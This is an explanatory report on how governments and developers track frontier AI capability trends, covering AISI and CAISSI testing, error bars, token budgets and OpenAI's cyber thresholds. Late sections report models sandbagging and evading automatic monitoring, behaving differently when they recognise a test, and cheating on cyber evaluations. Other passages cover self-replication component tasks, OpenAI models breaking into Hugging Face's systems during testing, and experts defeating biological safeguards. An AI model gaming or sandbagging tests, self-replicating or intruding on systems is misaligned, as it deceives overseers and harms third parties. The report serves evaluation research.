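# Government trend-tracking of frontier AI capabilities for policymakers

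## What trend tracking is and who does it

Trend tracking of frontier AI means measuring successive AI models in a comparable way to estimate how fast their capabilities change. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, currently a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some governments and bodies that advise them track these trends so that ministers and legislators can judge the pace of change. For example, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that in late 2023 the best models succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts at software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025 they succeeded in over 40%.

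A minister who saw only the 2025 figure might fairly conclude that the systems are unreliable at such work. Comparing it with the 2023 figure also shows a more than eightfold rise in about a year and a half. A success rate cannot rise eightfold again from 40% because it cannot exceed 100%, so people who track trends also use measures with no upper limit, such as the length of task that a model can complete.

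### How a model is tested

Evaluators compare models by testing them on a set of tasks called a task suite. Each task needs an instruction and a way to mark the result. In a "capture the flag" exercise, common in computer security, the model has to find a hidden string of text in a practice system, and a program can check the answer. A written laboratory procedure is harder to mark, and the UK AI Security Institute has language models score such answers against a rubric. The suite should stay the same from one model to the next, because otherwise a higher score could come from either a better model or an easier test.

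The same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators run it repeatedly. The institute normally does ten runs per task. A model that succeeds in three of the ten has a success rate of 0.3 on that task, and its score is the average success rate across all tasks. The institute estimates the score's uncertainty, or standard error, by dividing the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the standard error is 8 percentage points with 25 tasks and 4 with 100. More runs make each task's success rate more precise, but the standard error remains large if there are few tasks.

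An AI system's score is easier to interpret next to a human baseline, which is the score or completion time of skilled people on the same tasks. Baselines can be measured or estimated, and the UK AI Security Institute has used both kinds. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions, which is a measured baseline. For the software tasks in the opening example, experts estimated how long each would take a human expert, so "an hour or more" is an estimate, not a measured time.

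A language model only produces text. To write and repair a program it needs a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. For example, the scaffold might run the model's code, return the error message and let the model try again. Evaluators call the combination an agent. Scaffolds can greatly affect results. On SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, the institute found that in late 2024 the average success rate with the best outside scaffolds was almost 40% higher than that of the strongest models with a minimal scaffold.

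Evaluators also have to decide how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a model may read and write during a task. This limit, called a token budget, keeps costs down but affects the measurement. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that raising its caps on computing effort changed the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier appeared to move. The last effect is a problem for trend tracking because a cap that an older model never reached may cut short a newer model that could use more tokens, making the trend line flatter than it should be.

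Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model's best performance in a test, including the choice of scaffold, budget and wording of the instructions. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledged in its trends report that it may underestimate the ceiling of capabilities, because it often has no access to fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), does not use as much computing power as it could while a model works, and does not always build special scaffolds. Its scores are therefore best read as a lower bound on what a determined user could achieve. If evaluators understate every model by the same proportion, the measured growth rate does not change, but putting more or less effort into later models than earlier ones can distort it.

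Every test suite eventually saturates, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Two models that score 97% and 98% may differ greatly on harder work, and the curve of scores over time will flatten even if models keep improving. Saturation is also easy to confuse with other causes. When the advantage of good scaffolds on SWE-bench seemed to shrink in recent tests, the institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark was saturating, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

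### Who does the measuring

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a part of the British government that was established in 2023 and has tested frontier systems since November of that year. In the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair recalled that the science department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* put the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and called AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. In October 2026, the government announced a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

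The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models through agreements with the companies that make them. At Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, and six months later AISI noted that Britain had not yet introduced new legislation. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that developers continue to work with it because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk", though AISI depends on their cooperation, so he has an interest in explaining it this way. The companies let AISI send requests to a model through a software interface, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from those on the public version.

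The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its present name in 2026. An executive order that year directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre's job is to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, and to help companies develop voluntary standards. As CAISI, it was also meant to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to SSTI, an American organisation that follows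 innovation policy.

Like AISI, the centre relies on voluntary agreements, some of which give it deep access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which let evaluators test whether a model could carry out dangerous requests it might otherwise refuse.

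Very little of this now reaches the public. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said that the centre had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear political influence over the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. A month before the AP article, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre still issues guidance. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices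 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things. But nobody outside government can use the centre's test results to track trends while they remain unpublished.

Two non-profits do some of this tracking. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) developed the time horizon, which is the length of tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The UK AI Security Institute used METR's method for its own trend in computer-security tasks. Epoch AI collects data on AI development and estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Neither non-profit can compel a developer to do anything. The Associated Press noted that large AI companies can limit independent evaluators' access and dispense with their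 evaluations.

The main international product is the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit. It reviews published research without running new tests, and it is not binding on governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. The interim edition of May 2024 brought together representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, on a model inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

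Government institutes also work with one another directly. In late 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. A wider network of institutes, which Britain helped to launch, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By the end of 2025 the British institute, the American one and the network had all dropped "safety" from their names. AISI's remit narrowed with its change of name. In February 2025 the science department (DSIT) published *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which directed the institute towards risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech.

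### The proposal of 2021 and what became of it

The argument for this kind of work is older than any of the institutes. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), of the University of Cambridge and the AI company Anthropic respectively, made it in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. The paper pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had no systematic measures for AI. Officials convened experts when something came up, which was too slow and ad hoc. The paper distinguished measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time so that officials can notice a meaningful change. Trend tracking is monitoring, in this sense, of AI capabilities.

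They wanted governments to do much of the tracking themselves. Outside contractors could help, but officials should set the objectives and keep the core data, partly because the work would train public servants who understood the technology. They warned that a government could fund a measurement body that had no connection to the people making policy. They also predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap in knowledge between the state and the companies would widen, and surprised policymakers would legislate in a hurry. Private interests would then pay for measurement schemes that suited them.

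Two years later, the question was still largely how to design government monitoring. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (July 2023) examined how the British government could monitor AI and which gaps it was well placed to fill. AISI began testing within months, and Britain has since come closest to the 2021 plan. It has technical staff inside government, and the UK government promised in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the trends report, that the findings would inform policy decisions. AISI intends to publish regular editions of the report, and in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* it had already revised its estimate of how quickly AI cyber capabilities are improving.

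AISI's trends report is narrower than the statistical service Whittlestone and Clark proposed, which would have tracked research publications, spending on AI, the spread of AI across industries, bias in face recognition, and recorded cases of harm. The report covers some social effects, such as political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, but most of it concerns security.

The institutes have more access to companies' models than the proposal called for. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to study what was commercially available, and they expressly did not advocate privileged access to companies' internal information. AISI and CAISI both test models before release. This gives governments earlier warning, but it also makes them depend on developers' cooperation, which they don't need when testing public products.

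Their prediction about private measurement is harder to judge. The Associated Press reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and of Anthropic, Clark's own company, had been promoting independent evaluation firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing would then play. The companies control access to their models, but an outside firm may still do honest and careful work, so this falls short of the capture by commercial interests predicted in the 2021 paper.

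Some researchers now want AI companies' reporting to be required by law rather than voluntary. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for whistleblower protection for employees. It concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, but argues that if governments cannot see into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

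## How a trend differs from a pass-fail test

The usual safeguard against releasing a dangerous model is a pass-fail test, which assesses one model against a fixed level, and a decision depends on the result. Trend tracking uses many of the same tasks and scoring methods for a different purpose, and an error that spoils a pass-fail test can be harmless in a trend.

Some large AI developers run pass-fail tests under their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds in areas such as cybersecurity, and commits the company not to deploy a model that poses a risk of severe harm until it has built sufficient safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High", the level below "Critical", if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

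OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests the company uses to decide whether a model is High: professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, attacks on flaws in web applications, and a complete operation against a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient, partly because the simulated network has no defenders who might notice an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

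| | Trend tracking | Pass-fail test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How fast are the best models improving? | Has this model reached a level that requires action? |
| What evaluators study | A series of models over months or years | One version of one model |
| Who acts on the result | Ministers, legislators and agencies, if they choose | Usually the developer, under its own policy |
| How often | Continually, with periodic publication | Before release, and again after major changes |
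| What is published | A rate, such as a doubling time | A verdict on a named model |
| Most damaging error | One that grows or shrinks over time | One that puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold |

Not every study of a single model is a pass-fail test. In 2026 AISI published evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, but it set no level that these models had to stay below. Developers decide what to do with the findings, and according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's work helps them make "risk-aware deployment decisions".

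A pass can also become outdated. The UK AI Security Institute lists several reasons to retest a model after release, including new tools, a major update, or outsiders finding a better way to draw out its abilities. In the institute's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both simulated network attacks.

A change of status may reflect only a small change in capability. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%, a difference of about one challenge in 34. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag exercises.

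Capability can also change a great deal without a change of status. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* confirmed that the company had rated its previous models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. Yet in the spring, the UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the institute's earlier trend for cyber tasks, a change that OpenAI's levels alone did not show.

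### Constant and changing errors

Suppose that the time horizon of the best models doubles every six months, from one hour to 16 hours over two years. Evaluators see only the part of this true horizon that their tests capture, and how much they capture depends on elicitation. The table compares tests that always capture half of the true horizon with tests that start at half and improve steadily until they capture all of it. All horizons are in hours.

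| Month | True horizon | Tests always capture half | Tests improve from half to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |

If the tests always capture half of the true horizon, the measured doubling time is still correct, because halving every figure leaves the ratios between them unchanged. But a pass-fail test set at eight hours triggers late. The models reach eight hours in month 18, and the tests show this only in month 24, one doubling time later, when the true horizon is already 16 hours. A developer whose safeguards depended on that test would have gone six months without them. In general, if tests capture a fraction *f* of the true horizon and the doubling time is *d*, the delay is *d* × log₂(1/*f*), so tests that capture a quarter are two doubling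 times late.

Improving elicitation has the opposite effect. The eight-hour test now gives its warning in month 19, about one month late instead of six, and every result after the first is closer to the truth. But the trend overstates progress, because measured horizons grow 32-fold over the two years while true horizons grow 16-fold. Extending the measured trend for another year would give a horizon of about 90 hours, when the true figure would be 64.

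Pass-fail testers therefore have good reason to use the best methods they can find, while people who track trends have good reason to keep their methods the same. METR (2026) describes two common ways to decide how much a model may spend on a task: set the same amount for every model, or keep spending until the score stops rising. A fixed amount suits a trend, so the UK AI Security Institute holds its cyber trend to 2.5 million tokens per task and accepts that this understates what models can do. The institute also keeps the limit because, without it, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

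OpenAI keeps changing its cyber tests. It rebuilt its set of capture-the-flag exercises in July 2025 and added scenarios to its simulated network in August and November 2025 and February 2026. These changes keep the tests hard enough to be useful for the next decision, but scores from different versions cannot be combined into a trend.

Refusals cause a similar conflict. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes to avoid mistaking a cautious model for an incapable one. That is sensible for a safety decision, but refusal rates can vary widely between models. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave only a safe partial answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. With such differences, a trend would partly measure how willing each model was to answer, whether evaluators counted refusals as successes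 or failures.

Tests rarely understate every model by the same proportion, although the first case in the table assumed they do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured time horizons at 80% success on its cyber tasks under different token budgets. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14. These models would therefore fail a pass-fail test set at eight hours with the smaller budget and pass it with the larger one. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

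The same pattern appears outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from two developers on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably, although extra tokens helped little on some benchmarks. They recommend comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range. This costs more, but it would give trend trackers comparable figures and pass-fail testers a result closer to the model's full capability.

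The choice of model version also affects a trend differently from a pass-fail test. For some models released before 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. This may make the older models look better than they were at the time, which would make progress seem slower. In a pass-fail test, the later version would be the right one to test because people have access to it.

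### Why legislators need a rate

Legislation takes longer than a generation of models lasts. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 three to four months apart. A legislator who drafts a bill around the abilities of one model can expect several newer models to come out before the law takes effect.

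A pass-fail result for today's model is less useful to a legislator than an estimate of what models will be able to do when the law takes effect. That estimate depends heavily on the rate of improvement. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. If models can complete one-hour tasks now, in two years they would be able to complete eight-hour tasks at the slower rate and tasks of about 34 hours at the faster one.

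The institute does not offer its trends as forecasts, and describes the curve it fits to its cyber results as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. It has good reason to be careful, since its estimate of the doubling time fell by almost half in three months. But legislators have to assume something about the future. If they write rules for today's models, they are assuming zero growth, which fits the evidence worse than either of the institute's estimates.

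Agencies that do not legislate also need time. The trends report uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of or anticipating a capability and malicious people being able to make practical use of it. Governments can use this time to strengthen their defences. Good safeguards on the leading models lengthen the buffer, but not indefinitely, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly. AISI tracks the pace of cyber progress to help governments prepare, and works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses on security. A business may need a year to replace old software, so it needs a warning well before a dangerous model arrives.

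### The case against relying on trends

Critics can fairly object that nobody is obliged to act on a trend. The UK government's factsheet gives no figure at which a minister or company must act. By contrast, OpenAI's thresholds had practical consequences. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had Critical cyber capability. By then, the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities at first.

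OpenAI imposed these duties on itself. It wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and decided what followed. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, less than two weeks after its first warning about Astra. The definition of Critical in the September announcement had not changed since August, so there is no sign that OpenAI moved this threshold to suit the model. It could still do so in future, and an independent trend would then help outsiders see that capability had continued to rise. A legislature could also attach duties to a trend, for example by requiring a review of the law if the doubling time fell below a stated figure.

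Trends can also hide differences between developers. The UK trends report does not name models, and most of its charts follow the best result so far from any developer. This matters most for safeguards. The institute's testers needed ten minutes to get past the biological-misuse safeguards of one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute attributed the variation mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences, and it found that basic, widely available methods still worked on some very recent models. A trend line through those two results would therefore overstate the industry's progress on safety.

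The objection is weaker for capabilities, because a minister who wants to know what attackers might soon be able to do needs to know about the most capable model, and who developed it is secondary. For safeguards, a trend line that follows the best performer is the wrong guide, since a malicious user can choose to attack the weakest model. Governments need named results to assess safeguards, and they can still obtain them if a trend is published.

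### Where the two meet

Pass-fail tests can provide rough evidence of a trend if the developer publishes the date of each result. In November 2025 OpenAI judged one of its coding models to be below High in cybersecurity, but in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* it expected rapid progress to continue and models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It repeated this in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, for a model that came out in December. The company was already using a trend, though it gave no rate, to anticipate the result of a pass-fail test. Its next steps were:

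- 5 February 2026: OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out.
- 7 August 2026: it could not rule out Critical for Astra.
- 1 September 2026: it concluded that Astra was Critical.

The two "cannot rule out" announcements, in February and August, are six months apart. This interval is approximate because OpenAI announced the February decision on the day it launched the model, but announced the August one the day after it reached its conclusion, well before launch. The first and last of these dates are almost seven months apart, but they are less alike, because the February decision was a precaution and the September one was a positive finding.

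The dates also depend on who is judging. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that on a plain reading of the framework those models had already reached Critical (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). If he is right, the interval was shorter than six months.

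Any choice of dates gives only one interval at one company. High and Critical are defined in words, and nobody has measured the distance between them, so the interval cannot give a doubling time or predict the next level. But a legislator can see from it that a company moved from its second-highest level of concern to its highest in less time than most bills take to pass.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a threshold based on the rate of AI progress. It tests for a sustained twofold acceleration. To apply it, evaluators need a reliable trend from before the acceleration and another from after it. For example, if capability had been doubling every six months, they would look for it to double every three months.

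This means that errors in trend tracking can also affect a pass-fail decision. The improving tests in the table would make steady progress look 1.25 times as fast as it was. On AISI's cyber tasks, the larger token budget alone made the trend about 1.6 times as steep. Anthropic's test concerns AI progress as a whole, so these figures do not apply to it directly, but they show how far a change of method can move a measured rate towards a twofold threshold.

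Requiring the acceleration to be sustained guards against false alarms caused by one unusually good model. It also delays the finding, because evaluators must wait for several models before confirming the new pace. If they waited a year while capability doubled every three months, capability would grow sixteenfold before they could declare the threshold crossed, compared with fourfold at the old rate.

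## Choosing tasks, models and human comparisons: the UK Frontier AI Trends Report

The British government's main public record of AI trends is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released on 18 December 2025. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. For the report, AISI chose which models to test, which tasks to set and which people to compare the models with. These choices affect both how capable the models look and how fast they seem to improve.

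### Choosing the models

The report covers large language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by then, though it warns that the report may leave out some recent ones. AISI focused on the most capable models that organisations were likely to use for high-stakes work, and included some open models to see how quickly capabilities spread. It began testing in November 2023, so it must have tested earlier models some time after their release.

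In the charts that plot the best result so far, the line rises when a new model beats every earlier one and otherwise stays flat. A flat stretch may mean that no developer released a better model, or that AISI did not test one that was released.

Events in 2026 showed how AISI could miss new models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentioned reports from September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If AISI misses a whole generation, its trend line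 will stay flat while the frontier advances, then jump when testing resumes.

AISI leaves the models and companies unnamed because it wants to show general trends rather than rank developers. Anonymity may also make companies more willing to give access. But outsiders can't test the same model and compare their score with AISI's, or see whether one developer accounts for most of the increases in a trend line.

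### Choosing the tasks

Tests that software can mark are the easiest to repeat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and as many in chemistry, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. In longer tasks, a model must write a complete laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Language models mark it from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AISI also places agents in simulated environments, such as a network of computers that they must break into stage by stage.

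Other tests need people, such as specialists who try to get past a model's safeguards. "Human uplift" studies compare people who can use a model with people who have only the internet. AISI also studies how models affect their users, such as whether people become emotionally dependent on them. These studies are slower and harder to repeat for every new model, and several appear in the report as single findings rather than trends. For example, AISI surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so daily. In Whittlestone and Clark's terms, this survey is measurement and would become monitoring if AISI repeated it.

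AISI withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This also prevents developers from training models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, but it means outside scientists can't check whether a task measures the skill AISI has in mind. They can examine some of the methods, since AISI has published its framework for building cyber tasks and a paper on its self-replication tests.

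### What the error bars cover

Suppose AISI tests a model on 20 tasks, and the 20 success rates have an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The standard error is then:

0.35 / √20 ≈ 0.08

An error bar of one standard error either way would run from 0.42 to 0.58. A 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide, from 0.35 to 0.65.

Even with unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks, the standard error would stay above 0.07, because most of the spread comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. It uses computing power more efficiently, but it can't make up for a shortage of tasks.

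The formula treats every task as an independent observation. If the 20 tasks were ten pairs of near-identical exercises, the model would tend to pass or fail both tasks in a pair, and the evaluators would have only ten independent observations. The standard error would then be 0.11. AISI's error bars would be too short wherever its tasks overlap like this.

When two models are compared, separate error bars can make a real difference look uncertain. Both models attempt the same tasks, so evaluators can subtract one score from the other task by task. Suppose a newer model does better by 0.10 on average, and the standard deviation of the 20 differences is 0.15. The standard error of the improvement is then about 0.03. The improvement is about three times that, so it is probably real, even though the two models' error bars overlap. AISI advises readers not to over-interpret small differences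 between points. This is sensible for readers who can see only the separate bars, but overlapping bars do not prove that progress has stopped.

Best-so-far lines are also prone to a small upward error, because a model can set a record partly by luck. If five models each had a 50% chance of solving any of the 20 tasks on each run, the highest of their five scores would average about 54% with ten runs per task. This four-point error matters little when scores have risen by 40 points, but it could account for a small step at the end of a line.

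None of these calculations covers mistakes that affect all the tasks at once. If the scaffold is poor or the marking too generous, every score moves in the same direction, but the error bar stays the same length. The error bar also doesn't show how closely the tasks resemble real work.

### The results and their human baselines

The table gives some of the main results. An asterisk marks model scores calculated from AISI's figures, which are relative to the experts' score.

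| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% | Level set by the experience a person would need |
| Biology questions | About 23%* (2022) | About 61%* | PhD holders or equivalent: 38% |
| Chemistry questions | Below the experts until the third quarter of 2024 | Above the experts | PhD holders or equivalent: 48% |
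| Biology troubleshooting | Below the experts until 2024 | Just over 80%* | Experts: 44% |
| Self-replication component tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% | None |
| Expert time to defeat biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later | Measured in expert time |

The cyber tasks have four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In the UK AI Security Institute's results, models first averaged above 20% on apprentice tasks in the last quarter of 2024, and reached 50% three quarters later. The report defines an apprentice inconsistently, as someone with less than one year of experience in its summary of milestones and one to three years of professional work in its glossary. This does not affect the trend, since the tasks are the same for every model, but a minister should interpret a 50% success rate differently depending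 on which definition is used.

A model completed an expert-level task for the first time in the second quarter of 2025. Such tasks usually require at least ten years of experience, and one success does not show that the model could do them reliably. AISI also reported results for the first three of nine stages on a simulated network, and models rarely completed the second or third. That finding is out of date, because a version of Claude Mythos Preview has since completed both of AISI's simulated attacks.

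In biology and chemistry, AISI divides a model's score by the experts' score, so 1.0 means the model matched the experts. This makes it easy to see when models overtook the experts, but harder to compare subjects. A model that answered every question correctly would score 2.6 in biology, where the experts scored 38%, and 2.1 in chemistry, where they scored 48%. The biology line therefore has more room to rise, regardless of the models' ability.

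The comparison also depends on who counts as an expert. AISI treated four or more years in biosecurity policy, for example, as equivalent to a doctorate, but a policy specialist may know a lot about dangerous pathogens and little about laboratory technique. The average score also doesn't show how well the best experts did, which matters because a laboratory with a hard problem would normally ask a specialist in that problem. AISI's claim that models have "far surpassed" PhD-level expertise is best read as a comparison with these experts' average score on these questions.

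Troubleshooting questions, which are about what to do when an experiment has gone wrong, are closer to practical work. A model first outperformed the experts on these in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could. Another set of tests had three kinds of task, with questions that included photographs, such as bacterial colonies in a dish. The experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three, and a model beat them on two in the second quarter of 2025.

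Language models mark the troubleshooting answers, and AISI says that checking the quality of this marking remains a significant focus of its work. A marker that favoured long, fluent answers would give the models being tested an advantage over scientists who wrote short, correct ones. If the marker stayed the same, this bias would probably distort the comparison with people more than the trend across models, though it could still distort the trend if newer models wrote longer answers.

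The self-replication tests measure whether a model could copy itself to other computers without human help. AISI divides this into tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing a financial service's identity checks. The rise from 5% to 60% is an average across 11 of its 20 tests. Two frontier models had exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025.

If a model had to complete four stages in a row and succeeded at each 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, so a 60% success rate does not mean a 60% chance of self-replication. Success also varied by stage. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves to new machines and staying there. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection.

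### Errors in the measured pace

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that plotting later versions of older models at their original release dates can understate the pace of progress. Suppose a model could solve 10% of a set of tasks when it came out in March 2023, and 15% after an update that autumn. AISI tests the updated version and plots 15% at March 2023. If a new model scores 45% in March 2025, the chart shows a rise of 30 percentage points in two years, when the true rise was 35. Testing an old model with a scaffold developed after its release would have a similar effect, because the model would score higher than users could have achieved at the time.

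AISI also tried to measure how much its ordinary tests understate models' abilities. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, including the model's instructions and access to tools. AISI reports that the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by 9.8 percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised one needed.

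Criminals or hostile states could spend more than two weeks on it. The effect on the pace is harder to judge because the experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether newer models gain more from a good scaffold than older ones did.

A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape automatic monitoring. It then used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 records of its past tests for unprompted sandbagging. The monitor found no case in which a model reasoned explicitly about underperforming on purpose, though a few models identified the situation as a test and behaved differently. The check would miss sandbagging that a model did not mention in its written reasoning, but widespread sandbagging would be hard to reconcile with the steep rise in scores.

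Other errors make models look better than they are. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A scoring program that checks only for the right string of text will count a shortcut as a success, so a high score may partly reflect skill at exploiting the test. If newer models cheat more often, or more cleverly, the measured trend will be too steep unless evaluators read the records and remove those successes.

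Most of the limitations AISI states would lead it to underestimate the models, and for 2025 underestimation was probably a larger error than overestimation. The finding on cheating is a reason not to assume that this will always be the case.

### From test scores to the laboratory

A model's high score on biology questions is worrying mainly if it means the model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that models help novices. In one study, non-experts used frontier models to write protocols for recovering a virus. Their odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. AISI also had some model-written protocols checked in a real laboratory and found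 that they were feasible.

The other evidence comes from internal studies in which novices did the laboratory work themselves. AISI reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates, so readers can't tell how many would have succeeded without a model. The link with heavier use is also weak evidence that the model helped, because more determined novices may both use the model more and do better work.

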